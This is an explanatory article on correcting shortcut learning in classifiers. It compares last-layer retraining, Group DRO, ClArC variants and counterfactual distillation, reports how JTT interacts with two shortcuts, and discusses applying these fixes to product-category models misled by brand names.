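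In the invented catalogue, the balanced set would contain at most 25 listings from each group, or 100 in total. Only these listings need group labels. Ideally, they should be left out of the model's original training, because the model may otherwise have memorised the answers, and examples with almost no error provide almost no gradient. But setting aside all 50 exceptions would leave none for that training.

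*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared last-layer retraining and Group DRO with three newer methods. Its nine tests used five sets of images, including faces with a watermark and tissue samples from two hospitals. In eight of the tests, each of the smallest groups had only eight training images and two validation images. All the methods started from the same flawed networks.

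Two of the newer methods first find the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the misleading cue. The projection method, P-ClArC, then sets every picture's activations to the same value along that direction, so the later layers can't use the cue. RR-ClArC instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.

The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training examples. An image generator changes a picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label.

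The table averages results over all nine tests. The first score column shows the plain average of accuracy across groups, and the second shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Extra information it needs | Average across groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | group labels for a balanced set | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | group labels for all examples | 71.3% | 48.4% |
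| P-ClArC | labels for the cue in a sample | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | labels for the cue in a sample | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | a reliable teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests. But it failed in one, on tissue samples, where the average didn't improve and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. RR-ClArC did well on average but was very sensitive to its settings. Group DRO gave smaller, steadier gains.

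This ranking is tentative, partly because Bender helped invent CFKD and the teacher in these tests was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Last-layer retraining had to reuse pictures the network had already seen, and in most cases the network already classified them all correctly. The retraining did much better in the one test with 93 pictures per group, where the average across groups rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. Group DRO usually trains a model from the start, but here it had to repair a finished one. The smallest groups had only two validation pictures, so chance strongly affected which settings looked best.

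Delzer and Bender note that ordinary training sometimes did as well as the special methods in earlier comparisons. The safest reading is that Group DRO and last-layer retraining still help when there are a reasonable number of exceptions, and that creating exceptions can work better when there are very few.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining need examples from every group, while CFKD can work with none from the missing groups. This difference matters for a brand's first product in a new category. A version of CFKD for product titles would look for brand swaps that change the model's answer and ask a person whether the category had changed too. The person would keep the label "refrigerator" for a title that names the product, and would discard a swap that replaced "kleenex" in a one-word search. This would avoid many of the misleading titles that automatic swaps produce, but the evidence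 for CFKD so far comes from images.

P-ClArC is less suitable for brands. It removes a cue for every category, and Delzer and Bender warn that a cue can be misleading for one category and legitimate for another. In a search model, removing the direction for "Samsung" would help a search for a refrigerator but harm a search for a phone case. RR-ClArC can limit its penalty to chosen categories, but that wouldn't help when the brand in the same product title matters for one search and not for another.

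### When one fix strengthens another shortcut

The carton watermark study also includes a dataset with two shortcuts. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. City cars usually appeared in front of a street and beside an object such as a fire hydrant, while country cars usually appeared in front of a rural scene and beside an animal such as a cow. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when one or both cues were misleading.

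| Training method | Accuracy on the usual mix | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| JTT, first model trained for one pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −37.6 |
| JTT, first model trained for two passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Separate last layer for each shortcut | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

When the first model trained for one pass through the data, JTT nearly halved the effect of the background but increased the effect of the object. With two passes, it reduced the effect of the object but increased the effect of the background. Both versions helped when the two cues were misleading together, but a test of only one shortcut would have shown only the improvement or only the harm. When the first model trained for 40 passes or more, JTT made almost no difference.

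The same could happen with product titles. If all 25 brand-A refrigerators in a catalogue have "smart" in their titles, giving them 19 times the weight could train a model to classify products as refrigerators based on that word. It would then do well on the brand-A refrigerators in the test set but misclassify the company's first smart oven. An engineer who reduces reliance on the brand should therefore also test whether the model relies on other words common in the exceptions.

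The last row of the table shows a method the researchers designed for several shortcuts. They made a set of altered pictures for each shortcut, swapping the background or the object, and trained a separate last layer on each set. Another small classifier estimated which kind of change a new picture contained and combined the layers accordingly. The method reduced both effects and lowered the score on the usual mix by about one point, but someone had to identify the shortcuts first.

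### Naming the intended feature in a prompt

An engineer can also tell a language model which cue to use. For example, one prompt in the experiments that ranked 37 text features by strength told the model to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contained, "ignoring every other property of the text". Naming a feature usually helped with fine-tuned models, including in most cases where that feature had been losing to another. It worked less well for some features that were already very strong, and these sometimes became weaker. In a model with 27 billion parameters, it helped even with difficult features such as lying.

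A shop could fine-tune its classifier with an instruction to categorize items by what they are and ignore who made them. This takes very few resources, and the shop could still instruct the model to use the brand for other tasks, such as finding accessories. But the experiments did not test brands, and their training data contained no examples where the two cues conflicted. In a real catalogue where the brand is more reliable than the product word, training would still reward the model for following the brand.

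An instruction may also do little for a shop that trains a simple classifier on embeddings from an unmodified language model. The probes in the experiments worked this way, and naming a feature hardly changed how the model represented the passage itself.
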